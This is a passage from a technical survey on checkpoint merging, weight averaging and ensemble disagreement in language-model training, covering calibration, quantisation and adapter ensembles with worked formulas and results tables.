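If no curvature is negative, the last term cannot be negative either, so the merged model's loss is at most the mean loss of its checkpoints. The formula does not guarantee that the merged model beats the last checkpoint or the best one. The QAM results are consistent with this. The merged models beat the mean score of their checkpoints in 105 of 108 comparisons, the latest checkpoint in 219 of 270, and the best checkpoint for each task in 147 of 270. The last comparison is hard because nobody can pick the best checkpoint for every task in advance.

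### Current practice

SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging checkpoints as the last step in pretraining a model with 688 billion weights. The team averaged the last six checkpoints, which were 25 steps (about 1.6 billion tokens) apart. Together they span about 8 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of the pretraining data. By then the team had lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak and was holding it constant. SK Telecom says it merged the checkpoints to reduce the variance of the final solution, and reports that the merged model was consistently stronger than any of the six.

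SK Telecom's team weighted the checkpoints unequally, using a rule that it calls "1 − √" and says favours recent checkpoints. Applying the same curve to the updates as a decay would favour older checkpoints, giving the oldest of six about 41% of the average and the newest about 9%. The team therefore probably applied the curve directly to the checkpoints' shares. Anyone copying a merging recipe needs to know whether its name describes the shares or the decay applied to the updates.

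In *PCMIND-2.1-KAIYUAN-2B Technical Report*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) averaged checkpoints of a smaller model for another reason, to offset an incomplete learning-rate decay. They had sorted much of the training text by quality, with the best last. A steep decay would have wasted that text, since the model would have trained on it at a very low learning rate, so they lowered the rate only to a fifth of its previous value and averaged the last eight checkpoints. The eight had mean scores between 70.8 and 71.9 on four short benchmarks, with no upward or downward trend, so the team weighted them equally.

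Like learning-rate decay, an equal average of eight checkpoints shrinks the last updates, to as little as an eighth of their size. But the averaging window covers only about 21 billion tokens, roughly a tenth of the final training phase, whereas a decay to nearly zero would have affected much more of that phase. In a trial with a 1.5-billion-weight model, the full recipe raised the mean benchmark score from 50.56 to 50.99 compared with shuffled data and ordinary decay. The trial changed the data order, the schedule and the averaging together, so it does not isolate the contribution of merging.

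The German-English model Soofi S had much less noise left to remove. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, trained it on 20 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, lowered the rate a hundredfold over the next 5 trillion, and kept it there for another 1.58 trillion. A final decay to zero brought no clear improvement on benchmarks, so they discarded it and evaluated a single checkpoint from before the decay. Averaging checkpoints from the low-rate stage would have imitated much the same decay, so it probably would not have helped much either.

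### Averaging after a decay

Ousherovitch and Wang tested the overlap between averaging and decay directly. They used NanoChat, an open package for training small language models, and returned a mixture of the last weights and the equal average of the last K checkpoints:

(1 − α) × last weights + α × equal average

They call this terminal shrinkage averaging. With α = 0 it returns the last weights, and with α = 1 it is LAWA.

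The main experiments trained a model with 286 million weights for 3,000 steps and averaged eight checkpoints, 32 steps apart. The score was bits per byte, the NLL in base-2 units per byte of text. NanoChat's usual schedule lowers the learning rate to 5% of its peak. Over five data orders, the full average was worse than the last weights by 0.0007 bits per byte, while α = 0.4 was better by 0.0008. At α = 0.4, the last checkpoint makes up 65% of the average and each of the others 5%, so the multipliers on the updates fall from 1 to 0.65. Under the full average they fall to 0.125, which was evidently too much additional decay for a run whose learning rate had already dropped.

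Next, Ousherovitch and Wang stopped the decay earlier. The table gives the change in bits per byte relative to the same kind of model at the 5% rate, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Final learning rate | Last weights | Partial average, α = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of peak | +0.0009 | −0.0005 |
| 15% of peak | +0.0038 | −0.0008 |

A higher final learning rate harmed the last weights but helped the averaged model. The averaged model's improvement is within its margin of error at 10% and only just outside it at 15%. The difference between the two columns is much more certain, because it had the same sign for every data order at both rates. This difference also appeared, more weakly, with plain AdamW in place of NanoChat's mixed optimiser.

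A single step explains the pattern. If a step of size η moves the weights from w to w − ηg, where g is the gradient, then mixing the last weights with the average of the two points gives

w − (1 − α/2)ηg

The mixture moves as if the learning rate had been smaller, so the best learning rate is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − α/2), which is 2 with full averaging (α = 1). A developer who tunes the learning rate for the last weights and then averages will therefore have set it too low for the averaged model.

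In a larger NanoChat model, a 15% final rate with α = 0.7 lowered the loss from 0.7202 to 0.7196 bits per byte, and the loss fell in all three pairs of runs. The reduction required no extra training steps, but it was only about 0.1%.

### Lag, noise and low precision

An average of checkpoints can be out of date or keep too much noise. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization*, measure both using only each checkpoint's share of the average. Let the newest checkpoint have age 0, the one before it age 1, and so on. The lag is the mean age, Σ (age × share). If the checkpoints' fluctuations are independent and equally large, the remaining noise, as a fraction of one checkpoint's variance, is Σ share². The formulas give these values for ten checkpoints.

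| Rule | Lag | Noise left |
|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint only | 0 | 1 |
| Halfway between the last checkpoint and the equal average | 2.25 | 0.325 |
| Exponential, each share 0.8 times the next newer one | 2.80 | 0.138 |
| Linear, rising with recency | 3.00 | 0.127 |
| Equal | 4.50 | 0.100 |

Linear shares have a third less lag than equal shares and only slightly more noise. Wang, Shen and colleagues proved that linear shares have the least noise possible for their lag. The halfway mixture (terminal shrinkage averaging with α = 0.5) is inefficient, because exponential shares leave less than half as much noise with little more lag. The assumption that all checkpoints are equally noisy fits a constant learning rate better than NanoChat's decaying one, where the last checkpoints are less noisy.

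The right balance also depends on the numerical precision at which the model will run. Many developers quantise a model after training, rounding each weight to one of a few levels so that the model needs less memory. Two bits allow four levels and four bits allow sixteen. In the paper's simplified model, the error from rounding a weight at b bits is proportional to 1/(2ᵇ − 1)², so it is 25 times as large at two bits as at four. This error also grows with the noise in the weights, because noise widens the range that the levels have to cover.

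Coarse rounding is predicted to favour smoother averages, and fine rounding more recent ones. Wang, Shen and colleagues trained models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters and averaged ten checkpoints, 500 steps apart. For the smallest model, the ranking of equal and linear weighting of the checkpoints did reverse between two and four bits. For the largest, a merged model had lower mean perplexity after rounding than models trained with two learning-rate decay schedules, under both rounding methods they tried. The advantage was greatest at two bits.

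These models are small by 2026 standards, and two-bit rounding is severe. Still, the reversal means that no set of shares is best for every use, and the merge with the lowest loss at full precision may be the wrong one to compress.

### Merging across branches

Merging checkpoints from one run cannot remove an error that they all share. Huang, Tian and colleagues addressed this problem in mid-training, a stage after general pretraining that focuses on skills such as reasoning and mathematics. At that stage, extending a single run had stopped helping and eventually lowered benchmark scores.

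Their method, Trajectory Soup, starts several branches from one pretrained checkpoint. The branches use the same data distribution but differ in data order, learning rate, batch size, schedule or optimiser. The developers keep a branch only if its training loss is within 1% of the baseline's. In each branch they average the K checkpoints with the lowest validation loss, and then they average the branches. Near a minimum, they model the expected excess loss of the result with N branches as

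bias + V₁/(N × K′) + V₂/N

V₁ is the noise within a branch, V₂ is the variation between branches, and K′ is the number of independent checkpoints equivalent to the K selected ones. Adding checkpoints from one branch reduces only the middle term, while adding branches reduces the last two. Averaging cannot remove an error common to all the branches, because that error is part of the bias.

They tested this on a mixture-of-experts model with 7.9 billion weights, 1.3 billion of them active for each token. The branches ran for up to 600 billion tokens, with a checkpoint every 25 billion.

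| Merged model | Total training | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoints of one run | one run | 68.55 |
| Final checkpoints of several shorter branches | the same | 68.43 |
| Trajectory Soup with shorter branches | the same | 68.72 |
| Final checkpoints of several full-length branches | several runs | 68.67 |
| Trajectory Soup with full-length branches | several runs | 68.96 |

With equal compute, branching and merging gained 0.17 points over merging within one run. This margin is small, particularly as each row is the best of the configurations tried. A smaller model gave the same ordering, with a margin of 0.09. A test that fixed both the number of candidate checkpoints and the number merged at 12 gives better evidence for the role of branches. Merging six checkpoints from each of two branches beat merging 12 from either branch at every training length compared.

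The choice of checkpoints to merge mattered as much as the branching. With full-length branches, choosing checkpoints by validation loss scored 68.96, using all of them scored 68.60, and using only the last few from each branch scored 68.35. The last result counts against the common practice of merging the last checkpoints saved, though it comes from runs that had begun to get worse. The best merges used about 10 to 16 checkpoints in total, and adding more either brought no consistent gain or lowered the score.

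Huang, Tian and colleagues also compared the main directions in which pairs of branches had moved. Interpolating between two branches helped more when their directions were less aligned (a correlation of −0.80). Variety among branches is therefore useful even when the result is a single network, as long as the branches stay close enough to average.

### Loss, benchmarks and calibration

Developers judge these merges by loss, perplexity and benchmark scores, which are not enough to determine how merging affects calibration. Accuracy does not take into account how much probability the model assigns to its answers. Loss does, but it can fall either because the probabilities match the observed frequencies better or because the model has become better at telling cases apart.

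NLL can improve even as calibration gets worse. A model that answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and always assigns its answer a probability of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, with an NLL of 0.61. If a second model is right 90% of the time but always assigns its answer a probability of 0.97, its NLL is lower, at 0.38, but its confidence is 0.07 too high.

Accuracy can also be misleading. In the adapter experiments of Onal and colleagues, SWA raised accuracy but made the NLL much worse. Fine-tuning on small sets of questions encourages overconfidence more than pretraining does. Merged base models may therefore well do better, but a gain in benchmark accuracy is not enough to show this.

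Comparing the last checkpoint directly with the merged model would take little computation. Both can answer the same held-out questions, and their calibration errors can be compared before and after temperature scaling. A difference that remained after scaling would show that merging had changed more than the overall level of confidence. The comparison should include questions unlike the training text, because the image classifiers that SWA improved on familiar photographs were still badly calibrated on unfamiliar ones.

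## How much disagreement survives a shared training history (2024 to 2026)

Pretrained language models are already close to calibrated, even without merging. In November 2026, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested 45 public base models, which had not been fine-tuned for conversation. They fitted corrections that changed each model's probabilities without using the text, then scored the results on other passages. No correction lowered any model's loss by more than 0.34%. For the Pythia and Qwen models, the calibration error on the most likely next token was between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points.

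These tests could have missed some miscalibration, because a small gain from recalibration shows only that these particular corrections had little to fix. Recalibration lowered the loss of the 405-million-weight Pythia model by at most 0.0007 nats per byte of text. Averaging the predictions of eight such models, trained with different random seeds, gave a loss 0.026 nats per byte below the individual models' average, a gain about 40 times as large. A model's probabilities can therefore match the observed frequencies even though the model misses a lot of the information in the text.

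### Visible and invisible loss

Even a perfect predictor of text has some loss, because the next word is often uncertain. Anything above that floor is avoidable. For a calibrated model, the avoidable loss equals the information about the next token that the text contains and the model's prediction lacks. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore treat it as the model's epistemic uncertainty, and split it in two:

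mean member loss − floor = (mean member loss − ensemble loss) + (ensemble loss − floor)

They call the first part visible and the second invisible. Their ensemble averages the members' logits, so the visible part equals the average KL divergence from the ensemble's prediction to its members' predictions. It therefore measures disagreement and can be computed without knowing the correct answers.

If the two-weight model is given the input (1, 1) and the answer is "yes" half the time, its two members have NLLs of 2.507 and 0.813, a mean of 1.660. Averaging their logits gives an NLL of 1.127, and a perfect forecaster would get 0.693. The members' mean avoidable loss is therefore 0.967 nats, of which 0.533 shows up as disagreement between them and 0.434 does not. If both members were late checkpoints of the first run, each would have an NLL of 2.507 and they would agree exactly, so none of the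 1.814 nats of avoidable loss would show up as disagreement.

If a family of models is too small to represent the right prediction, its posterior can concentrate on the best available approximation, with very little uncertainty. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give this as their main reason for distrusting Bayesian methods confined to one family. A seed ensemble can also miss errors from shared data and training methods. Since random seeds don't necessarily cover the posterior, an exact posterior might reveal some of what a seed ensemble misses.

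### Disagreement in larger models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured both parts on 96 passages from web pages that Common Crawl collected in August 2026, because the models were less likely to have trained on recent text. They made 72 comparisons among public models and trained their own character-level models, which predict text one byte at a time.

In each family, the visible loss fell roughly as N^(−γ) and the invisible loss as N^(−α), where N is the number of weights. The fits in the table exclude the smallest Pythia and C4 models. With all Pythia sizes included, γ is 0.14.

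| Family | Weights per model | Models per size | γ, visible | α, invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million to 405 million | 6 to 10 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 7 million to 1.3 billion | 3 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 191 million to 1.3 billion | 3 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Delphi | 447 million to 9.7 billion | 3 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 paired with Qwen3 | 0.5 billion to 15 billion | 2 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
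| Character-level | 0.9 million to 170 million | 2 or 3 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

A tenfold increase in model size lowers the visible loss by 17% to 37% and the invisible loss by 32% to 53%. Larger ensemble members disagree less, but their shared errors shrink faster than their disagreement does, so disagreement reveals a larger share of the remaining loss. The Qwen row is weaker evidence than the others because its pairs combine two generations of models with different training data.

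Three Delphi models with 9.7 billion weights had a mean loss of 0.4463 nats per byte, and their ensemble had a loss of 0.4355. An ensemble of three gives, on average, about two thirds of the reduction in loss that an unlimited number of models would, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues multiply the difference by 1.5 to get 0.0162. They use the lowest loss of any model they tested, 0.3337, as the floor. The visible share, which is 0.0162 divided by the gap between the mean loss and the floor, is then 14.4%, up from 9.3% for the smallest Delphi models.

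The true floor is probably lower. At 0.26, the lowest value their fits allow, the visible share for the largest Delphi models would be only 8.7%. The upward trend also depends on the floor, and in the public families it would reverse if the floor were below roughly 0.14 to 0.20. For models with a trillion weights, the fitted curves give a visible share of 13% to 33%, which would still leave most of the avoidable loss invisible, but this is a long extrapolation.

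In 2025, Andreas Kirsch described a collapse of epistemic uncertainty in large models, finding that ensemble disagreement decreases with scale. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider this compatible with their own findings, since disagreement can shrink in absolute terms while its share of the avoidable loss grows. They add that Kirsch did not consider the errors caused by limited model size. An overseer who watches only the amount of disagreement could therefore overestimate how strongly a larger ensemble's agreement indicates knowledge.

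Size affected disagreement more than the other factors tested. Beyond a moderate amount of training, extra data hardly changed how much the character-level models disagreed. Longer context also had little effect after an initial drop in disagreement. Disagreement fell most slowly on tokens that are hard to predict, which may explain the small exponents.

Disagreement can also help locate a model's errors. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a stronger model as a stand-in for the truth and tried to predict the smaller models' distance from that model in each context. For the largest Qwen pair, disagreement explained 54% of the variation in distance, while the entropy of a single model explained 10%. Disagreement was also the better predictor for the largest models in the other public families, but entropy was better for character-level models of every size. The stronger model came from the same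 family in the Qwen and Delphi tests, so those tests would have missed errors common to the whole family.

### Ensembles against one larger model

A developer could spend the same compute on one bigger model instead of an ensemble. Both options reduce loss by less as models grow, but the benefit of extra size shrinks faster, so the fitted laws imply that ensembles eventually have the lower loss.

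The size at which a pair would overtake a single model of twice the size is very uncertain. For Pythia, with the training data held fixed, the estimates range from 3 trillion to 1,600 trillion weights per member. For DataDecide models trained on C4, with total training compute held fixed, they range from 20 billion to 750 billion. These ranges reflect only the uncertainty about the floor.

Most of the ensembles that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured had a higher loss than the larger single model. One exception was a pair of DataDecide models with 371 million weights each. Its loss was 0.0056 nats per byte lower than that of a 759-million-weight model trained on the same amount of data. But the pair tied with a 598-million-weight model trained on 24% more data, using about the same total compute as the pair. On specialised text such as chess games, folk tunes and formal proofs, where members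 disagreed more, many ensembles beat the larger model.

Whether an ensemble beats a larger single model therefore depends heavily on how much data is available. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, by Konwoo Kim and colleagues, ensembles beat larger single models when both reused a limited corpus many times with carefully tuned regularisation. Giving the larger model more fresh text cancelled the DataDecide pair's lead, but that isn't possible when the corpus is limited. Taiga Abe and colleagues had argued in 2022 that a larger single model can match an ensemble. Both conclusions could be right under different limits on data.

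### The cost of branching late

The ensembles above mostly need a full pretraining run for each member. To see how much disagreement would survive a cheaper method, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split character-level runs partway through. Each copy kept all its weights trainable and saw the same remaining data in a different order. Let b be the amount of training before the split and T the total. They split runs after 0.5%, 2.5%, 12.5% and 62.5% of the training and compared the resulting pairs with pairs trained independently from the start. Over five model sizes, they found

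share of disagreement lost ≈ 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

The table applies this formula. The last column gives the training compute that a pair saves by sharing the first part of the run.

| Training shared | Disagreement lost | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | 0.25% |
| 2.5% | 17% | 1.25% |
| 12.5% | 34% | 6.25% |
| 50% | 63% | 25% |
| 62.5% | 70% | 31% |
| 90% | 82% | 45% |

Sharing only the first eighth of training removes about a third of the disagreement and saves very little compute. This fits Fort and colleagues' finding that the random initialization matters more than data order. In the character-level runs, changing the data order as well as the initialization increased disagreement by only about 4%.

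The extra members that branching allows don't make up for this. Training two full runs takes as much compute as training three branches that split halfway. Under the formula, and if the usual correction for ensemble size holds for branches, the three branches would show about a quarter of the disagreement that an unlimited number of independent runs would, compared with half for the two full runs.

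The formula's figure for 90% shared training is an extrapolation, since no pair of models shared more than 62.5%. The formula never predicts that more than 86% of disagreement is lost, but models that share all their training are identical and can't disagree. This makes the formula unreliable for checkpoints from the last thousandth of a run. Each model size had only one original run and one independent run for comparison, so the formula doesn't account for variation between repeated experiments.

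Larger models may lose less of their disagreement when they share part of their training. On held-out educational web text, pairs of models that shared the first 62.5% of training kept 25% of the disagreement found between independently trained models at 2.7 million weights, and 38% at 170 million. Nobody knows whether this trend continues in models thousands of times larger.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried to restore the lost disagreement with a diversity penalty. After a split at 62.5%, they trained the new branch to make predictions that differed from the original run's. At full strength, the penalty increased disagreement 2.3 to 2.7 times across four model sizes, but mostly by making the branch less accurate. The members' mean loss rose by nearly as much as the disagreement, and by slightly more at one size. The penalty barely changed the ensemble's own loss when they averaged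 logits, and raised it at every size when they averaged probabilities.

### From branches to checkpoints

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that the same limitation applies to SWAG and other methods that estimate a posterior from the last part of a single run. They infer this without having run SWAG. The inference is reasonable because two branches train separately after they split, whereas a later checkpoint continues training from an earlier one. But successive checkpoints also differ in how much training they have had, which adds some disagreement, and SWAG's constant learning rate may move its checkpoints further apart than the decaying rate at the end of these branches would.

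More direct evidence about checkpoints comes from image generation. A diffusion model turns noise into an image by repeatedly predicting what the clean image looks like. Developers often improve the result by combining a strong model with a weaker one:

guided prediction = weak + w × (strong − weak)

The guidance scale w is usually above 1, which pushes the prediction away from the weak model's. Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues argue in *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) that this works because it amplifies the difference between the two models' random errors until the predictions vary as much as real images do. Errors that both models share cancel in the subtraction. An earlier checkpoint of the strong model shares more of its errors than a weak model from a separate run does, so the difference is smaller and the best w should be larger.

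The test used two training runs of a small ImageNet model that differed only in their seed. If a model retained everything it had seen with equal weight, a checkpoint from a quarter of the way through training should need a scale 1.29 times that of an independent model, and one from three quarters of the way through should need 2.65 times. The measured ratios were about 1.0 for the earlier checkpoint and between 1.6 and 2.2 for the later one, depending on how image quality was scored.

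If the two checkpoints' random errors are about equally large, a ratio of R corresponds to a correlation of 1 − 1/R². The errors of the final model and the three-quarter checkpoint would then correlate at about 0.6 to 0.8. Backour and colleagues attribute the lower ratios to forgetting. SGD keeps moving the weights towards recent batches, so the final model shares little with an early checkpoint.

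This would favor ensembles that include early checkpoints, but the evidence is weak. By one of the two quality scores, guidance with the earliest checkpoints often didn't help. In those cases the best scale was 1 for both kinds of weak model, so the ratio was 1 whether or not their errors are related. The character-level experiments, however, found a lasting effect of shared early training.

### Adapters on a shared backbone

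Members of a low-rank adapter ensemble share even more than late branches do, because they all use the same frozen network. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze their character-level models after 62.5% of the training and trained pairs of adapters on the remaining data. The adapters in a pair disagreed 9% to 18% as much as independent models did, and a quarter to half as much as branches that could change every weight.

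Higher-rank adapters, which can change more of the network, predicted better. But even at the highest rank tested, half the width of the network, adapters disagreed less than half as much as full branches. Two adapters together also predicted worse than one model whose weights had all continued to train. The adapters used different optimiser settings from the full branches, so their low rank may not be the only cause.

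Results for classifiers look much better. *LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) compared 16 adapters on one frozen vision transformer with 16 fully fine-tuned copies of the same network. The table gives accuracy in percent and ECE on CIFAR-100 and on skin lesion photographs. The last column is the AUROC for separating SVHN's house numbers from CIFAR-100 images.

| | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ECE | Skin lesion accuracy | ECE | SVHN AUROC |
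|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fully fine-tuned network | 76.6 | 0.145 | 84.1 | 0.139 | 0.764 |
| One adapter | 79.6 | 0.014 | 83.2 | 0.085 | 0.859 |
| 16 fully fine-tuned networks | 79.8 | 0.100 | 85.8 | 0.105 | 0.748 |
| 16 adapters | 82.5 | 0.035 | 88.0 | 0.037 | 0.899 |

The adapter ensemble did best on all three tests of accuracy and detection. On CIFAR-100, it used about a fourteenth as many parameters as the full ensemble but took about as long to train. On the skin lesions, the adapter ensemble's members disagreed with one another more than the fully fine-tuned networks did. Mühlematter and colleagues found that each adapter added strong new directions to the weight matrices, nearly at right angles to those the other adapters added, while full fine-tuning kept the matrices close to their original structure.

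This is consistent with the character-level result, because the fully fine-tuned networks also started from the same pretrained weights. Neither ensemble contained an independently pretrained model, so the experiment can't measure how much disagreement the shared pretraining had removed.

Many of the gains also came from switching to adapters, not from ensembling them. A single adapter was better calibrated than 16 fully fine-tuned networks on both datasets, and it accounted for about 70% of the adapter ensemble's improvement over a single fully fine-tuned network in detecting SVHN. That test used the highest class probability as its score and did not measure how much the members disagreed. On CIFAR-100, adding members made the adapter ensemble underconfident and increased its ECE, which temperature scaling corrected.

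Bayesian adapters replace the separate fine-tuning runs with a distribution over one adapter's weights. Laplace-LoRA trains an adapter normally and then fits a Gaussian around its weights, using the curvature of the loss. BLoB learns the distribution during training. Mühlematter and colleagues found that their ensemble classified film reviews as positive or negative with better accuracy and NLL than Laplace-LoRA, though Laplace-LoRA had a marginally lower ECE. Onal and colleagues had also found that separately trained adapters recognised unfamiliar questions better than SWAG did. But all these adapter methods leave the backbone fixed, so they can't represent uncertainty about what it learned in pretraining.

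Adapter disagreement can still help decide when to answer. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) record the lowest and highest probability that any adapter gives to each answer. Their system commits to an answer only if that answer's lowest probability is above the highest probability of every alternative. If the adapters give A between 0.45 and 0.70 and B between 0.20 and 0.50, the system returns both, even though A has the higher average.

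Manchingal and colleagues varied their adapters by changing the rank, the learning rate, the layers modified and the sample of training data. The adapters agreed on an answer, and the system committed to it, on 73–91% of multiple-choice questions. Of those answers, 89–98% were correct. When the researchers corrupted the accompanying text, the share of questions on which the adapters agreed fell from 87–92% to 65–71%.

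### Rescaling the disagreement

If sharing a training history makes disagreement too small, one remedy is to enlarge it afterwards. Temperature scaling can't do this selectively, because it changes the ensemble's confidence everywhere. *JUCAL*, by Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), uses two constants instead of one. It replaces each member's logits with

[mean logits + c₂ × (member's logits − mean logits)] / c₁

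and then averages the resulting probabilities. The constant c₁ is an ordinary temperature, while c₂ widens or narrows the gaps between members. Both come from minimising the NLL on held-out data.

Suppose two versions of the two-weight model have second weights of 0.3 and −0.3. On (1, 1), their logits are 2.3 and 1.7, and their mean probability is 0.877. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 10, the logits become 5 and −1, and the mean probability falls to 0.631. The adjustment lowers confidence only where the members already disagree, so on (1, 0), where both logits are 2, the prediction stays at 0.881.

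Heiss and colleagues tested the method on ensembles of fine-tuned language models for text classification. It reduced negative log-likelihood by up to 15% compared with the best existing calibration methods, and an ensemble of five models using it could beat temperature-scaled ensembles of up to 50.

But multiplying the disagreement has no effect where the checkpoints agree. Two late checkpoints with the same second weight would give the same answer on (1, 1) for every value of c₂. The right value is also hard to find from familiar data alone. On inputs like (1, 0), c₂ doesn't change the predictions, so the NLL is the same for every value. The held-out data used to choose c₂ must include inputs on which the members disagree.
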